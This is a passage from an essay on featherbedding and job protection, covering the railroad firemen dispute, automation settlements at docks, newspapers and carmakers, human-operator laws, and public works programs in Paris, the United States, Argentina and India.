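The railroads reluctantly accepted the report, but the unions rejected it. In March 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that the two sides had exhausted the usual legal procedures, which left the railroads free to impose new rules and the unions free to strike. Emergency Board No. 154's *Report to the President* (1963) warned that a stoppage would halt traffic on 92 percent of the country's rail mileage. President Kennedy proposed that Supreme Court Justice Arthur Goldberg settle the dispute, but the unions refused (National Mediation Board, 1963). On August 28, Congress prohibited a strike and ordered binding arbitration, which it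 had never before imposed in a peacetime labor dispute.

The arbitrators announced their decision that November. The National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964) explains that each railroad could list the crews it thought did not need a fireman, and the union could choose up to 10 percent of them that had to keep one. The railroads could eliminate the other 90 percent of the posts, but how quickly they could do so depended on who held them:

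| Fireman's length of service | What the award provided |
|---|---|
| Two years or less | Immediate dismissal with severance pay |
| More than two and up to ten years | The right to stay until the railroad offered a comparable job, then guaranteed earnings for five years |
| More than ten years | Work for life, or until the fireman retired or resigned |

Firemen who had hardly worked in recent years got less. The award took effect for firemen in May 1964, after the unions failed to overturn it in court, and expired in March 1966.

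Accounts of the dispute differ on how many firemen it involved. In 1962, Time's *Railroads* put the number on freight and yard engines at over 40,000. After the award, The Harvard Crimson gave 40,000 and Time gave 33,000. Emergency Board No. 208 cites a contemporary estimate of 30,000 jobs.

The lower figures fit the later record better, so the award probably covered between 30,000 and 33,000 jobs. According to Emergency Board No. 177's *Report to the President* (1970), the railroads eliminated about 18,000 jobs under the award, or roughly 60 percent of those it covered, which implies a total of about 30,000. The railroads also estimated that restoring those jobs would have cost $233 million in 1969, on top of the $179 million they were already spending on firemen. If every fireman cost the same, there were about 32,000 jobs before the cuts. The figure of 40,000 may be a count of people instead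 of jobs, since seniority lists included men who worked irregularly, or it may date from a year when there were more firemen.

In *Bhd. of R.R. Trainmen v. The Akron & Barberton Belt R.R. Co.* (1967), a federal appeals court noted that the railroads had removed 18,000 firemen and found comparable jobs for only 1,200. They had paid $36 million in separation benefits, an average of $2,000 for each fireman who left. The Crimson had expected the jobs to last longer, with only 3,500 men dismissed and most of the others staying until they died, retired, quit or took a comparable job.

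### The argument about safety

The unions said that firemen did have work to do. A fireman kept watch on the left side of the engine, passed signals to the engineer and dealt with mechanical faults. The Los Angeles Times article *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen’s Jobs Are a Thing of the Past* reports that the union also argued that railroads needed trained firemen for emergencies and as future engineers.

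The railroads and the firemen disagreed less than the publicity suggested. Emergency Board No. 154 found that the railroads accepted that most of the firemen's work on freight trains was necessary. The railroads argued that other crew members could do it, so two people in the cab would be enough instead of three. The firemen implied that the railroads could do without some of them on daylight yard and branch-line work.

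The arbitrators largely agreed with the railroads, because a brakeman usually rode in the cab of a freight engine anyway. The firemen's jobs were therefore make-work, but the arbitrators also found that firemen performed useful services, and called it irresponsible to say that they were paid to do nothing.

In 1970 the union tried again with new evidence: statistical charts linking a rise in accidents to the loss of firemen, and medical testimony about the stress on engineers who worked without one. The railroads replied that the changes in accident rates had little to do with firemen. Emergency Board No. 177 did not find the union's evidence compelling enough to depart from the earlier findings. Even if firemen prevented some accidents, bringing back 18,000 of them would have cost about $13,000 each a year, so they would have had to prevent a great deal of harm to justify the expense.

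Engineers had the most to fear from losing their partners, but in July 1964 they had won an extra $1.50 a day for working without a fireman. That extra pay weakens the evidence from January 1966, when their union's representative on a joint board that studied the award's effects supported the cuts. The railroads were sharing a small part of the savings with workers they still needed, as the government could in the earlier permit office example.

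### How the firemen held on until 1985

When the award expired, the firemen's union claimed that the old diesel agreement was back in force and struck twelve railroads, until a court stopped the strike a few days later. The Railway Labor Act keeps existing work rules in force until the two sides negotiate a change, and this had protected the firemen for years. The appeals court then sided with the railroads and ruled that the smaller crews would remain the rule until such a change.

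Firemen alone could no longer stop most freight trains, but they still had bargaining power when they joined with other railroad workers. In 1969 their union merged with three others to form the United Transportation Union, which had more than 262,000 members, including brakemen and conductors whose work the railroads needed. The new union struck three railroads over the firemen in July 1970. President Nixon ended the strike the same day by appointing an emergency board. In 1972 the union and the railroads agreed on new rules that did not require firemen on any particular freight or yard job. Firemen became mainly trainee engineers, although some still worked on passenger trains or moved locomotives around terminals.

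About 5,000 railroad firemen's jobs were left in 1985. That June, the union's leaders accepted a national contract that would send the question of eliminating those jobs to arbitration if negotiations failed. The union's rules let each occupation veto a national contract, and the firemen's committees rejected this one by 46 votes to 43. A small group whose work the railroads hardly needed could therefore hold up an agreement for a union of about 68,000 railroad employees and raise the threat of a national strike.

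Emergency Board No. 208 recommended eliminating the firemen's jobs as the men and women holding them left. It argued that unnecessary costs were making it harder for the railroads to compete with trucks, and that this competition had grown fiercer after deregulation. The board nevertheless called it "a tribute to their bargaining efforts" that the unions had kept firemen for 22 years after the arbitrators' decision. The union and the railroads agreed to phase out the job that October.

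### Three settlements over automation

Employers in other industries negotiated payment or job security for workers before automation had removed most of the work. The table compares three of these agreements.

| | West Coast docks, 1960 | New York newspapers, 1974 | Carmakers' jobs bank, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What employers gained | Freedom to use machines and smaller crews | Freedom to automate typesetting | More freedom to automate without layoffs causing a strike |
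| What workers gained | A fund of $29 million for benefits and guaranteed pay | Guaranteed jobs for life for about 1,800 printers | Most or all of their pay when the company had no work for them |
| How it ended | A new contract replaced it in 1966 | Retirements and buyouts; one paper canceled its guarantee in bankruptcy | The companies ended it in 2009 during the federal rescue |

The dockworkers came closest to selling their work rules for cash. These rules had limited the size of loads, required workers to handle some cargo more than once, and kept crews so large that some men could rest while others worked. In the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the longshoremen's union accepted that employers need not hire "unnecessary men". The employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, in addition to $1.5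 million they had already set aside. The money would top up longshoremen's pay if machines reduced their hours, but not if a decline in trade did. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of the annual payment.

Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, and by 1966 the fund had $13 million left. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the union paid it out as $1,200 bonuses to 10,000 full-time longshoremen. The next contract dropped the guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week, which was bad timing because shipping containers then sharply reduced the amount of work.

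The union still won the guarantee back. From July 1971, about 15,000 West Coast dockworkers struck for a total of 134 days, with a court-ordered break in the middle. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974) calls this the longest dock strike in the country's history. The new contract guaranteed fully registered workers 36 hours' pay a week, and in 1973 the employers promised not to reduce the registered workforce except as people left. The union had less success controlling work away from the ships. It won a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked near the ports, but a federal judge struck it down within months.

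Dockworkers had leverage because ships still had to pass through the ports, however few people it took to unload them. Mechanization may have increased each remaining worker's leverage, since one crane operator now controlled far more cargo. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) wrote in a letter that more recent contracts allow automation. Yet full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the association's *Contract Highlights*. The association represents employers and has a reason to make workers' pay look generous, but a union without bargaining power would be unlikely to obtain pay this high.

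New York's printers lost their leverage much faster. Their union's strike in 1962 and 1963 left the city without its main newspapers for 114 days. But computers would soon let office staff set type, so the printers could expect the next long strike to hurt the publishers less. In 1974, while they still had some leverage, they accepted automation at the New York Times and the Daily News in return for jobs for life.

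The printers kept their job guarantee even after they could no longer shut down the papers by striking. By the late 1970s the Times had stopped using metal type, and its printers had moved to tasks such as pasting strips of text onto pages. Their numbers fell through retirement and buyouts. At the Daily News, the guarantee lasted until the paper went bankrupt in the early 1990s. The paper could not afford it, and a prospective buyer did not want to take on the printers' contract. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the paper cancel the contract.

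The jobs bank depended more directly on the threat of a strike. General Motors and the United Auto Workers created it in 1984, and Ford and Chrysler adopted similar programs. Workers displaced by new technology and certain other changes stayed on the payroll while they waited for another job. Some took classes or did community work, while others did crosswords or watched television. By 2005 about 12,000 people were in these programs at the three companies and Delphi, a parts maker formerly owned by GM.

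Although idle autoworkers could not stop production themselves, their working colleagues could do so by striking. In 1998, strikes at two plants in Flint, Michigan, shut down almost all of GM's North American production because other factories needed their parts. By 2008 the companies were running out of money, and a strike would have risked putting the union members' own employers out of business. GM and Chrysler needed emergency federal loans, and the government required them to end the jobs bank as a condition. Both companies closed their programs in early 2009, and Ford soon followed. The terms of the rescue also prevented the union from striking GM or Chrysler over new contracts until 2015.

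Guarantees to named workers can remain in force after a union weakens, as the printers' did, because courts enforce them and their cost falls as the workers retire. Programs open to newly displaced workers are harder to protect, because their cost can rise just when the employer is in trouble. Both depend on the employer remaining able to pay. The dock settlement does not show whether protection can survive the loss of the power to strike, because the dockworkers never lost that power.

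### What the law forbids

Congress tried to ban featherbedding in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. The act made it illegal for a union to force an employer to pay "for services which are not performed or not to be performed". The Supreme Court interpreted this ban narrowly in *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. NLRB* (1953).

The case concerned a printers' practice called "bogus". Advertisers often supplied newspapers with molds for casting finished advertisements. The union's rules required printers to set the same advertisements again, check and correct them, and then melt down the type without using it. The Court ruled that this was legal because the printers did the work, even though the publisher did not want it. In a companion case, the Court allowed a musicians' union to insist that a theater hire a local orchestra when a touring band performed, because the local musicians were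 willing to play.

The ruling gave unions a reason to insist on useless work when they might have accepted payment for no work at all. From the employer's point of view, bogus was probably worse than paying printers to stay at home, since it also used up metal, machine time and space. (Unions and employers can still agree on severance pay or guaranteed hours, as the dockworkers did.)

Taft-Hartley's ban did not apply to the railroads, because the Railway Labor Act governs their labor relations. The Supreme Court ruled against the railroads in a case about telegraph operators on the Chicago & North Western Railway, some of whom worked as little as 15 minutes a day. Time reported that the Court held 5–4 that railroads must bargain with unions over eliminating jobs.

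### Automation clauses at the ports

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have resisted automation more firmly than those on the West Coast. On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike from Maine to Texas over pay and automation. They returned after three days, when employers offered raises of about 62 percent over six years. The two sides postponed talks on automation until January 2025.

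The union had leverage because importers had few other ways to bring in the containers that normally passed through these ports. It also benefited from striking five weeks before a presidential election. President Biden could have asked a court to suspend the strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act, but he declined. Donald Trump, who won the election, publicly backed the union's position on automation in December.

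Members approved the full contract in February 2025, and it runs until 2030. It prohibits fully automated equipment but lets employers introduce some semi-automated machinery. According to press accounts, employers must add at least one dockworker for each new semi-automated crane. The added job is useful if the crane needs an operator, but it becomes featherbedding as automation removes that need.

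Unlike the railroads in 1937, the port employers knew what the technology could do when they signed. They also limited the promise to six years. The union will have to defend it again in 2030, and its leverage will depend on whether the ports still need its members to operate. An employer that could run the cranes with AI during a strike would have much less reason to renew the promise.

### Laws that require a human operator

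Unions have also asked legislators to keep people in jobs that employers want to eliminate. Arkansas passed laws in 1907 and 1913 that set minimum crew sizes for certain train operations. Railroads later challenged these "full-crew" laws, arguing that they merely encouraged featherbedding, while the state defended them as safety measures, according to Justia's case summary. The Supreme Court upheld the laws in 1968, leaving it to legislators to weigh the conflicting evidence on safety.

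A law can protect jobs that workers could not protect by striking. A railroad that breaks such a law faces penalties even if it could easily replace the crew. Workers influence legislators through votes, campaign support and public fear of accidents. Legislators can also agree more easily than employers because they don't have to pay the wages.

But the protection can change with the government. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed requiring at least two crew members on most trains. Under the first Trump administration it withdrew the proposal, saying that accident data did not support it. Under President Biden it adopted a two-person rule in April 2024, with exceptions. The second person on a modern freight train is usually a conductor, who does more than the diesel fireman did, but the dispute is still largely about whether one person can run the train safely.

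Truck and taxi drivers are now seeking similar protection from driverless vehicles. California's Assembly Bill 33, introduced for the 2025 session, proposed banning autonomous vehicles from delivering commercial goods to homes or businesses without a human safety operator on board. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed two earlier bills that would have required an operator in heavy autonomous trucks. The Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, supported a 2025 proposal by Boston city councilors to require a human safety operator in commercial autonomous vehicles.

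New York law already required a driver. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing some driverless taxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the following month because it lacked support in the legislature. The drivers' side did not need a new law to keep the requirement in place.

These drivers would have difficulty winning the same rule through a strike. A company that starts with driverless vehicles has no drivers to walk out, and a strike at its competitors would send it more customers. If the required operators prevent enough crashes, their work is worth the wage to the public, even if the company would rather not pay it. If they don't, the jobs are make-work, and drivers will have won by law what the firemen won by contract in 1937. This time, however, the companies can already see how many vehicles the rule might cover.

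## Public works and relief jobs

The diesel firemen could count on support from brakemen and conductors whose work the railroads still needed. People in public works programs seldom have such colleagues. The government hires them because nobody else will, and if a road crew stops digging for a month, the main effect is to delay the road by a month. Even so, relief workers have sometimes won jobs and better terms.

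### How a public works program is set up

Officials first decide who can enroll. India's rural employment scheme accepted any rural adult willing to do unskilled manual work. The Works Progress Administration (WPA), the main American program of the later 1930s, mostly took people whom local relief offices had certified as poor, and normally only one from each family. Argentina's programs of the 1990s were for unemployed people from poor families. An open program grows automatically in a slump. When places are limited, applicants must persuade or pressure whoever assigns them.

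Relief jobs usually pay less than private ones so that participants will leave for other jobs and private employers will not lose staff. In October 2000, 95 percent of full-time workers in Argentina earned more than the country's main program paid. But low pay deters better-off people only if they have to do the work. *The Distributive Politics of Emergency Employment Programs in Argentina (1993-2002)* (Giraudy, 2007) cites a survey in which about 30 percent of participants were in the top half of earners or had some college education. Some participants could not do their projects because the organizations in charge had not contributed their share of the money.

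Someone must also choose the projects. In Argentina, town halls and nongovernmental organizations proposed them, local officials approved them, and the federal government sent the money through the provinces. Whoever ran a project could often choose its workers, and some gave out the jobs as patronage. Participants reported that they had to prove their party affiliation to get a job, and in some suburbs political brokers kept a third of the workers' pay.

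How easily a government can close a program depends on its legal basis. The French government closed the Paris workshops by decree. The WPA needed new money from Congress every year, so it would have ended if Congress had done nothing. In India, Parliament had to repeal a law.

### The National Workshops in Paris

In February 1848, during an economic slump, a revolution in Paris overthrew King Louis-Philippe. Under pressure from armed workers, the new provisional government promised to guarantee work to every citizen, and within days it set up the National Workshops.

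Enrollment grew from under 30,000 at the end of March to more than 100,000 by June, in a city of about a million people. The director, a young engineer named Émile Thomas, organized the men into squads of 11 and brigades of 56 with elected leaders. They leveled ground and planted trees, but there were far more men than tasks. A man received two francs for each day he worked. The rate for days without work was cut early on to one franc, so someone who worked two days out of six earned eight francs a week.

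The minister of public works, Alexandre Marie, hoped the men would support the government against its socialist rivals. For a while many did. But they also wanted useful work in their own trades, and by May many were moving closer to the socialists.

The revolution had given all adult men the vote, and most voters lived in the countryside. A steep new tax had convinced many rural voters that they were paying for idle Parisians. In April, voters elected a largely conservative assembly that wanted the workshops closed.

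On June 21 the government ordered unmarried members aged 18 to 25 to join the army or lose their places, and told the others to prepare to leave for work in the provinces. Two days later, barricades went up across eastern Paris. General Eugène Cavaignac's troops defeated the uprising, known as the June Days, by June 26. The official death toll was about 1,400, but historians' estimates reach several thousand. Courts sentenced more than 4,000 people to transportation overseas, and Cavaignac dissolved the workshops in early July.

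Probably no more than 50,000 people fought on the insurgents' side, so most workshop members stayed out of the fighting. Other poor Parisians fought against the insurgents. After the revolution, the government had also recruited thousands of young men, many of them unemployed, into a militia called the Mobile Guard at 1.50 francs a day. It was one of the most effective forces against the barricades.

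The workshops gave unemployed men leverage by bringing them together. Men who would otherwise have been scattered across the city now knew their brigade leaders and collected their pay together. But the government had nothing to lose from a strike and feared the men only as possible rebels, so it could send the men away once it had enough soldiers.

### Roosevelt's relief workers

President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress in January 1935 that relief was "a narcotic, a subtle destroyer of the human spirit". He wanted unemployed people to earn wages, even though relief payments would have cost less. That spring, Congress provided nearly $4.9 billion for relief and public works, and the Works Progress Administration (WPA) became the largest program funded with that money.

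The Works Progress Administration (WPA) employed about 3.3 million people at its peak in November 1938, and about 8.5 million over its eight years. Many of these jobs were not make-work, since they produced roads, schools and airports that Americans used for decades. But the workers had little leverage even when their work was useful, because a city that had waited years for a new school could wait a few more months if they stopped working.

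Relief workers had a union, the Workers Alliance, which the socialist David Lasser helped found in 1935. It merged with Communist-led groups of unemployed people in 1936 and claimed hundreds of thousands of members. The Alliance took up complaints about pay and dismissals, and WPA officials met with it. It also lobbied Congress for more jobs, knowing that WPA workers and their relatives had millions of votes.

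Roosevelt cut the program in 1937, then expanded it after a new recession began. The number of workers peaked in the month of the 1938 congressional elections. The workers' votes may have helped the Alliance's case, but unemployment had also risen so sharply that Roosevelt had good reason to hire more people even without union pressure.

His party lost many seats in those elections, and the new Congress was less friendly to relief. In June 1939 it required nearly all WPA workers to work 130 hours a month. Until then, the WPA had paid skilled workers the local hourly rate for their trade, up to a fixed monthly sum. For example, a bricklayer with a rate of $1.50 an hour and monthly pay of $90 would have earned it in 60 hours, which left him time to look for private work. Under the new rule, he would have had to work 130 hours for the same $90, or about 69 cents an hour. A laborer who earned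 $52 a month at 40 cents an hour would already have been working 130 hours and would have lost nothing.

Building unions led the strike that broke out in early July because they feared that cheap government labor would drag down private rates. The Workers Alliance joined them, and more than 100,000 people stopped work at the height of the strike.

Roosevelt told reporters, "You cannot strike against the Government." The WPA dismissed workers who stayed away for five days. In Minneapolis, where pickets had fought with police, a federal grand jury indicted more than 100 people under a clause in the new act that banned using threats to keep others from relief work. Courts convicted about 30 of them. The strikers failed to restore the old hourly rates.

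The same act required the WPA to dismiss most people who had been on its rolls for 18 months without a break. The WPA dismissed more than 775,000 workers under this rule in July and August. In November, a survey in 23 cities found that fewer than 13 percent of those dismissed there had found private jobs. Building unions had organized a strike for skilled workers, but nobody organized anything comparable for the dismissed workers, who no longer had jobs to strike from.

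The act also banned WPA pay for anyone who advocated overthrowing the government. In 1940 Congress explicitly excluded Communists, which hurt a union with many Communist organizers. The Hatch Act of August 1939 prohibited officials from using relief jobs to influence votes, after reports that WPA officials in Kentucky had pressed workers to back a senator whom Roosevelt favored. The law protected workers from their supervisors, but it also reduced what politicians could gain by giving people relief jobs.

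Lasser left the Alliance in 1940 and it soon broke up. The WPA closed in 1943, when war industries were short of labor. The program had never given anyone a right to a job, whereas the job guarantee bills that some members of Congress now support would.

### Argentina's roadblocks

In June 1996, people in two oil towns in Argentina's Neuquén province blocked a highway to demand food and jobs. The state oil company had laid off much of its workforce there after privatization. The provincial government ended the protest by handing out places in emergency employment programs. Other unemployed Argentines noticed, and the number of roadblocks rose from 140 in 1997 to 1,609 in 2002. Those who organized them became known as *piqueteros*, or picketers.

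Most of the places were in Plan Trabajar, a federal program that paid about 200 pesos a month, then worth $200, for up to six months. Garay (2007) argues in *Social policy and collective action* that the program itself helped unemployed people organize. It covered few of them and had no clear rules for choosing participants or renewing their places, which gave people a common grievance against the government. Community associations could also run projects. An association that blocked a road might win 100 places, set up a bakery or a brick workshop, and attract new members who wanted the next places it won.

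The associations took on some of the power of the party brokers they had displaced. Giraudy notes that many associations gave places only to people who agreed to join roadblocks. A woman who got her place this way was less dependent on the mayor, but she could lose it if she missed a protest.

Three studies tested whether roadblocks brought more relief jobs. Lodola (2003), in *Popular Mobilization and Geographic Distributive Paths*, started from Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward's theory that poor people gain more from disruption than from formal organization. He compared the Plan Trabajar money that each province received between 1996 and 2001 with its roadblocks, unemployment and party politics. Until 1999, provinces with more roadblocks did not get more money. Each additional roadblock was associated with about 63,000 more pesos in 2000 and about 40,000 more in 2001. At 200 pesos a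 month, that would have paid for 53 six-month jobs in 2000 and 34 in 2001.

The relationship disappears when Lodola leaves out Buenos Aires province. The province had about 47 percent of the country's unemployed but originally received only 7.5 percent of the money, mainly because it had a large social fund of its own. The strongest piquetero groups also emerged there. The government may have given in to them or may have been correcting the imbalance, and we cannot tell which from one province.

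Giraudy studied several programs from 1993 to 2002, measuring the number of places rather than the amount of money. After allowing for unemployment and politics, she found that each additional roadblock in a province was associated with about 19 more places per million inhabitants. Provinces with more seats in Congress than their population justified also received more places, while presidential elections made no difference. Presidents may therefore have used the programs to win over legislators more than voters.

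In *Partisanship and Protest*, Weitz-Shapiro (2006) compared two phases of Plan Trabajar. Like Lodola, she found that the effect of protest differed over time. The usual kinds of party favoritism mattered under only one of the two administrations.

These studies explain how governments divided the places better than they explain why the number of places grew so much. Giraudy's figures show an average of about 26,000 places in 1993 and 1.4 million in 2002, when the government launched a new program for unemployed heads of household. She estimates that the 2002 crisis added about 33,000 places per million inhabitants, the same number that 1,700 extra roadblocks in a single province would have added. But fear of unrest may have been part of the crisis effect, since crowds had forced President Fernando de la Rúa to resign in December 2001 and his successors had reason to fear being forced out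 too.

Causation could also run the other way, from spending to protests. Moscovich studied the provinces from 2002 to 2006 and found that federal spending made protests more frequent, especially when the money bypassed provincial governments. This fits Garay's account, because an organization with more program places to hand out can bring more people to its roadblocks.

Ravallion, Galasso and colleagues followed participants after a severe cut in one Argentine program. On average, those who left recovered only a quarter of the lost wage within six months and half within a year. Losing that much income gave people strong reason both to protest and to obey whoever could renew their place in the program.

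### The end of Argentina's programs after 2023

The programs continued after the crisis under a series of names. By 2023 about 1.4 million people were in one of them, Potenciar Trabajo, and many worked on projects run by social movements. Javier Milei became president that December after promising to stop roadblocks. His government sent police to clear the streets and announced that people who blocked roads would lose their benefits. It also froze the monthly payment at 78,000 pesos. Prices more than doubled in 2024, so by the end of that year the payment bought less than half what it had when Milei took office.

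Early in 2024 the government abolished Potenciar Trabajo by decree and divided its participants between two new programs. The minister responsible, Sandra Pettovello, said that only 1.3 percent of participants had found formal jobs, according to the business newspaper El Cronista. The decree also removed social movements and municipalities as intermediaries, Primera Edición reported. The movements could no longer hand out places, so they had less to offer new members. Blocking roads also became riskier for existing participants, who could lose the payment they wanted to protect.

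In March 2026 the government announced the end of the larger program, Volver al Trabajo ("Back to Work"), and offered vouchers for training courses instead. UTEP, the union of informal workers, went to court, and in April a judge ordered the payments to continue. An appeals court overturned that order on July 13, affecting some 900,000 people, according to La Nación's *La Justicia le habilitó al Gobierno dejar de pagar el plan social*. The judges noted that the program's rules had always limited it to 24 months and that nobody had challenged the limit in time.

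Nine days later, UTEP and other groups tried to block roads into the capital and clashed with security forces, according to La Nación's *Violento enfrentamiento entre piqueteros y las fuerzas de seguridad en protestas* (2026). Perfil's *La motosierra de Javier Milei puso fin al último plan social* (2026) says the government would not transfer participants to the training scheme automatically, and that the scheme pays no direct benefit. By September the payments had ended permanently, according to Primera Fuente's *Desaparece Volver al Trabajo* (2026). The government's budget bill for 2027 covers 200,000 people in the other program, Acompañamiento Social, according to Muñoz Pederzoli's *Planes sociales* (2026).

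UTEP's lawsuit won participants about three more payments. The roadblocks of July 2026 achieved nothing, although earlier roadblocks had gained people thousands of places in relief programs. By 2026 the police were more willing to clear roadblocks, the movements no longer controlled who got paid, and inflation had made the payment less worth fighting for.

### India's legal right to work

India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005, known from 2009 as MGNREGA, entitled every rural household to up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. People could apply to the village council without having to protest or have political connections. If officials did not provide work within 15 days, the state government owed them an unemployment allowance. The central government paid all the wages for unskilled work. Village assemblies helped choose projects, such as ponds and roads, and check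 the accounts.

The guarantee was hard to enforce. An applicant needed a dated receipt to prove that the 15 days had passed, and local officials had a reason not to issue one, because their state would have to pay the allowance. The central government was supposed to provide more money whenever demand rose, but it often budgeted too little and paid late. Workers were then less likely to ask for more days. In recent years, participating households averaged about 50 days of work a year, half of what the act allowed.

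Going to court could help, but slowly. In 2016 and 2018 the Supreme Court criticized the government for delaying wages and told it to compensate workers. In March 2022 the central government stopped all of the scheme's funds to West Bengal, an opposition-run state, because of alleged corruption. A court ordered it to restart the scheme there from August 2025, and the Supreme Court rejected the government's appeal that October. By then, workers had gone more than three years without work under the scheme. Parliament replaced the act that December.

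### What the replacement law changed

The new law, usually shortened to VB-G RAM G, took effect on July 1, 2026. It raises the guarantee to 125 days but changes who pays. People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* explains that the central government now sets a spending ceiling for each state in advance. Most states must pay 40 percent of the cost up to the ceiling and all of the cost above it.

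Suppose that a state's ceiling covers 10 million days of work and people ask for 14 million. Under the old law, the state paid none of the unskilled wages. Under the new one, it would pay 40 percent of them for the first 10 million days and all of them for the other 4 million, or 57 percent of the total. The state therefore saves money when the officials who receive applications turn people away, and above the ceiling it saves the full wage for each day of work refused.

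The central government says fixed allocations make budgets more predictable and the law directs labor toward durable projects such as water supplies and rural infrastructure (PIB, its press office, lists four priority areas). States can also suspend this work for up to 60 days a year during the busiest farming seasons, according to India Today NE's *President Murmu gives nod to VB-G RAM G Bill*. The suspension helps farmers who need laborers, but it weakens the laborers' bargaining position because they lose their alternative work when farmers need them most.

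The extra 25 days will mean little unless someone pays for them. In recent years nearly 60 million households a year have worked under the old scheme. If they all claimed 125 days at the new minimum of 300 rupees a day, wages alone would cost about 2.2 trillion rupees. The whole budget for 2026–27, including the states' share, is about 1.5 trillion, according to *VB-G RAM G* (2026), a report from the IANS news agency. (The old scheme's budget could not have paid for its full guarantee either.)

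In *VB G RAM G*, Sangeetha (2026) puts the states' cost at 353 billion rupees, four times as much as before. The official budget implies a higher cost, about 550 billion.

Official figures show that the VB-G RAM G program was large in its first months but gave each household little work. Workers had put in 317 million days by late September, according to Prokerala's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). A government statement in October, reported in Prokerala's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026), said that 22.3 million households had received work, which comes to about 14 days each. The statement gives daily rates of 300 to 450 rupees, but average pay in the September figures was only 283 rupees. Some workers may have earned less than the full rate because they did not finish the day's set task.

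Before the law took effect, the NREGA Sangharsh Morcha, a coalition of rural workers' organizations, demanded a halt to its rollout and new consultations. It alleged that officials were already restricting work and leaving wages unpaid, and that facial recognition attendance checks were excluding people (Nitnaware, *Rural workers' groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout*). Activists then called a nationwide protest for July 1 (The New Indian Express, *Activists demand repeal of VB-G RAM G, announce nationwide protest*, 2026). The law took effect that day as planned.

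### Crowds, votes, roadblocks and rights

The four cases differ in how many people they involved and in what those people could use against the government.

| Program | Workers | Share of the population | Main source of leverage | How the government overcame it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, June 1848 | Over 100,000 | About 10% of the city | Concentration in the capital | Troops |
| WPA, 1938 | 3.3 million | About 2.5% | Votes | A less friendly Congress changed the rules |
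| Argentina, 2002 | Up to 2 million | About 5% | Roadblocks | Policing, and an end to movements' control of places |
| India, 2026 | 28 million given work by October | About 2% | A legal right | Parliament replaced the law |

(The Argentine figure comes from Ronconi, Sanguinetti and Fachelli. It is higher than Giraudy's, perhaps because hers is an average for the year.)

The Paris workers were frightening because they were concentrated in one city, but this also gave the government a reason to disperse them. India's workers are already spread across more than 200,000 village council areas, which makes them much harder to disperse but would also make it difficult for them to paralyze a capital. Their numbers matter mainly at elections, when they also vote on caste, religion, prices and much else. A government can tell them that it has raised the guarantee from 100 days to 125, and many will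 discover the effect of the spending ceiling only when officials turn them away.

Roadblocks worked well for Argentines with no employer because the truck drivers, shops and factories that lost money could press the government to settle. But a six-month relief job gave little lasting security, so the movements had to keep blocking roads. The tactic depended on governors who would rather pay than send in the police.

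The Indian act protected people who could not organize a roadblock, since a laborer could in principle use it alone. It lasted two decades, far longer than the Paris workshops or the WPA. Governments may have had their own reasons for keeping such programs, including effects on crime and conflict that economists have tried to measure. Still, the act gave workers a legal claim against officials who failed to provide work, although workers could not stop Parliament from changing what officials owed them.

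## Whether providing jobs reduces unrest

A government that pays for make-work to keep the peace assumes that jobs calm people. Jobholders benefit from this assumption even if it is wrong.

### Five ways a job might calm people

A job provides income, which makes theft or a rebel group's pay less tempting. It also takes up time, so someone laying bricks at noon cannot be at a demonstration. If employers dismiss anyone the police arrest, workers have a job to lose by getting arrested. They also have a supervisor, who may notice when they are absent and hear what they say about the government. Work may also give them self-respect, which leaves them with less to be angry about.

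Experiments could in principle separate these explanations:

| How the job might calm people | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Income | Give some people the job and others the same money without work |
| Occupied time | See whether trouble falls only during working hours and returns when the job ends |
| Something to lose | Compare a payment that stops after an arrest with one that doesn't |
| Supervision | Give people the same task with and without a foreman who reports on them |
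| Self-respect | Compare useful work, work that people know is useless, and equal pay for no work |

Only some of these effects require a job. A grant also provides income that people can fear losing, and Argentina's government relied on that fear when it threatened to cut off anyone who blocked a road. Filling people's time requires an activity, though it need not be useful. If jobs reduce unrest through supervision, they may leave people with less power than a grant equal to the wage would.

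Jobs can also make unrest easier by bringing people together, as the Paris workshops did. A study that finds no change in unrest may therefore be measuring two effects that cancel out.

### Hiring minority men in China

Some of the best evidence that governments hire people to prevent unrest comes from China. Wen (2022), in *State Employment as a Strategy of Autocratic Control in China*, tested whether state-owned firms hired more men from ethnic minorities when the authorities had more reason to fear them. Simply comparing troubled places with quiet ones would not answer this, because unrest can close factories, layoffs can cause unrest, and a place where hiring had prevented unrest would look as if it had never been at risk.

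Wen instead used incidents in Xinjiang, the western region where some Uyghurs were seeking independence, to measure the threat of unrest in the rest of the country. Xinjiang itself was not in the sample. The design combines three comparisons:

- years that followed many incidents in Xinjiang with years that followed few
- counties where Uyghurs made up a larger share of the population in 2000 with counties where they made up a smaller share
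- minority men with everybody else

The last comparison matters because a trade boom or a reform of state firms would affect other workers too. Minority men made up more than 45 percent of China's known political prisoners but only 4 percent of its population, so a government worried about ethnic unrest had reason to hire them first. The data cover cities in 17 provinces from 2002 to 2009.

In a year with a typical number of incidents, the share of minority men in state jobs was 0.48 percentage points higher in a county with a Uyghur share one standard deviation higher. The share in private jobs fell by 0.33 points, and total employment barely changed. Minority men's salaries rose by about 742 yuan a year, or roughly $100. There was no clear change for minority women. Hiring did not respond to future incidents, which is consistent with the incidents causing the hiring.

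Wen describes the rise in state jobs as 22.6 percent of minority men's state employment, which greatly overstates it. Wen divides the increase of 0.48 percentage points by 2.13, the percentage of state firms' workers who were minority men. About 64 percent of minority men in the survey already worked for the state, so the increase raised that share by less than 1 percent.

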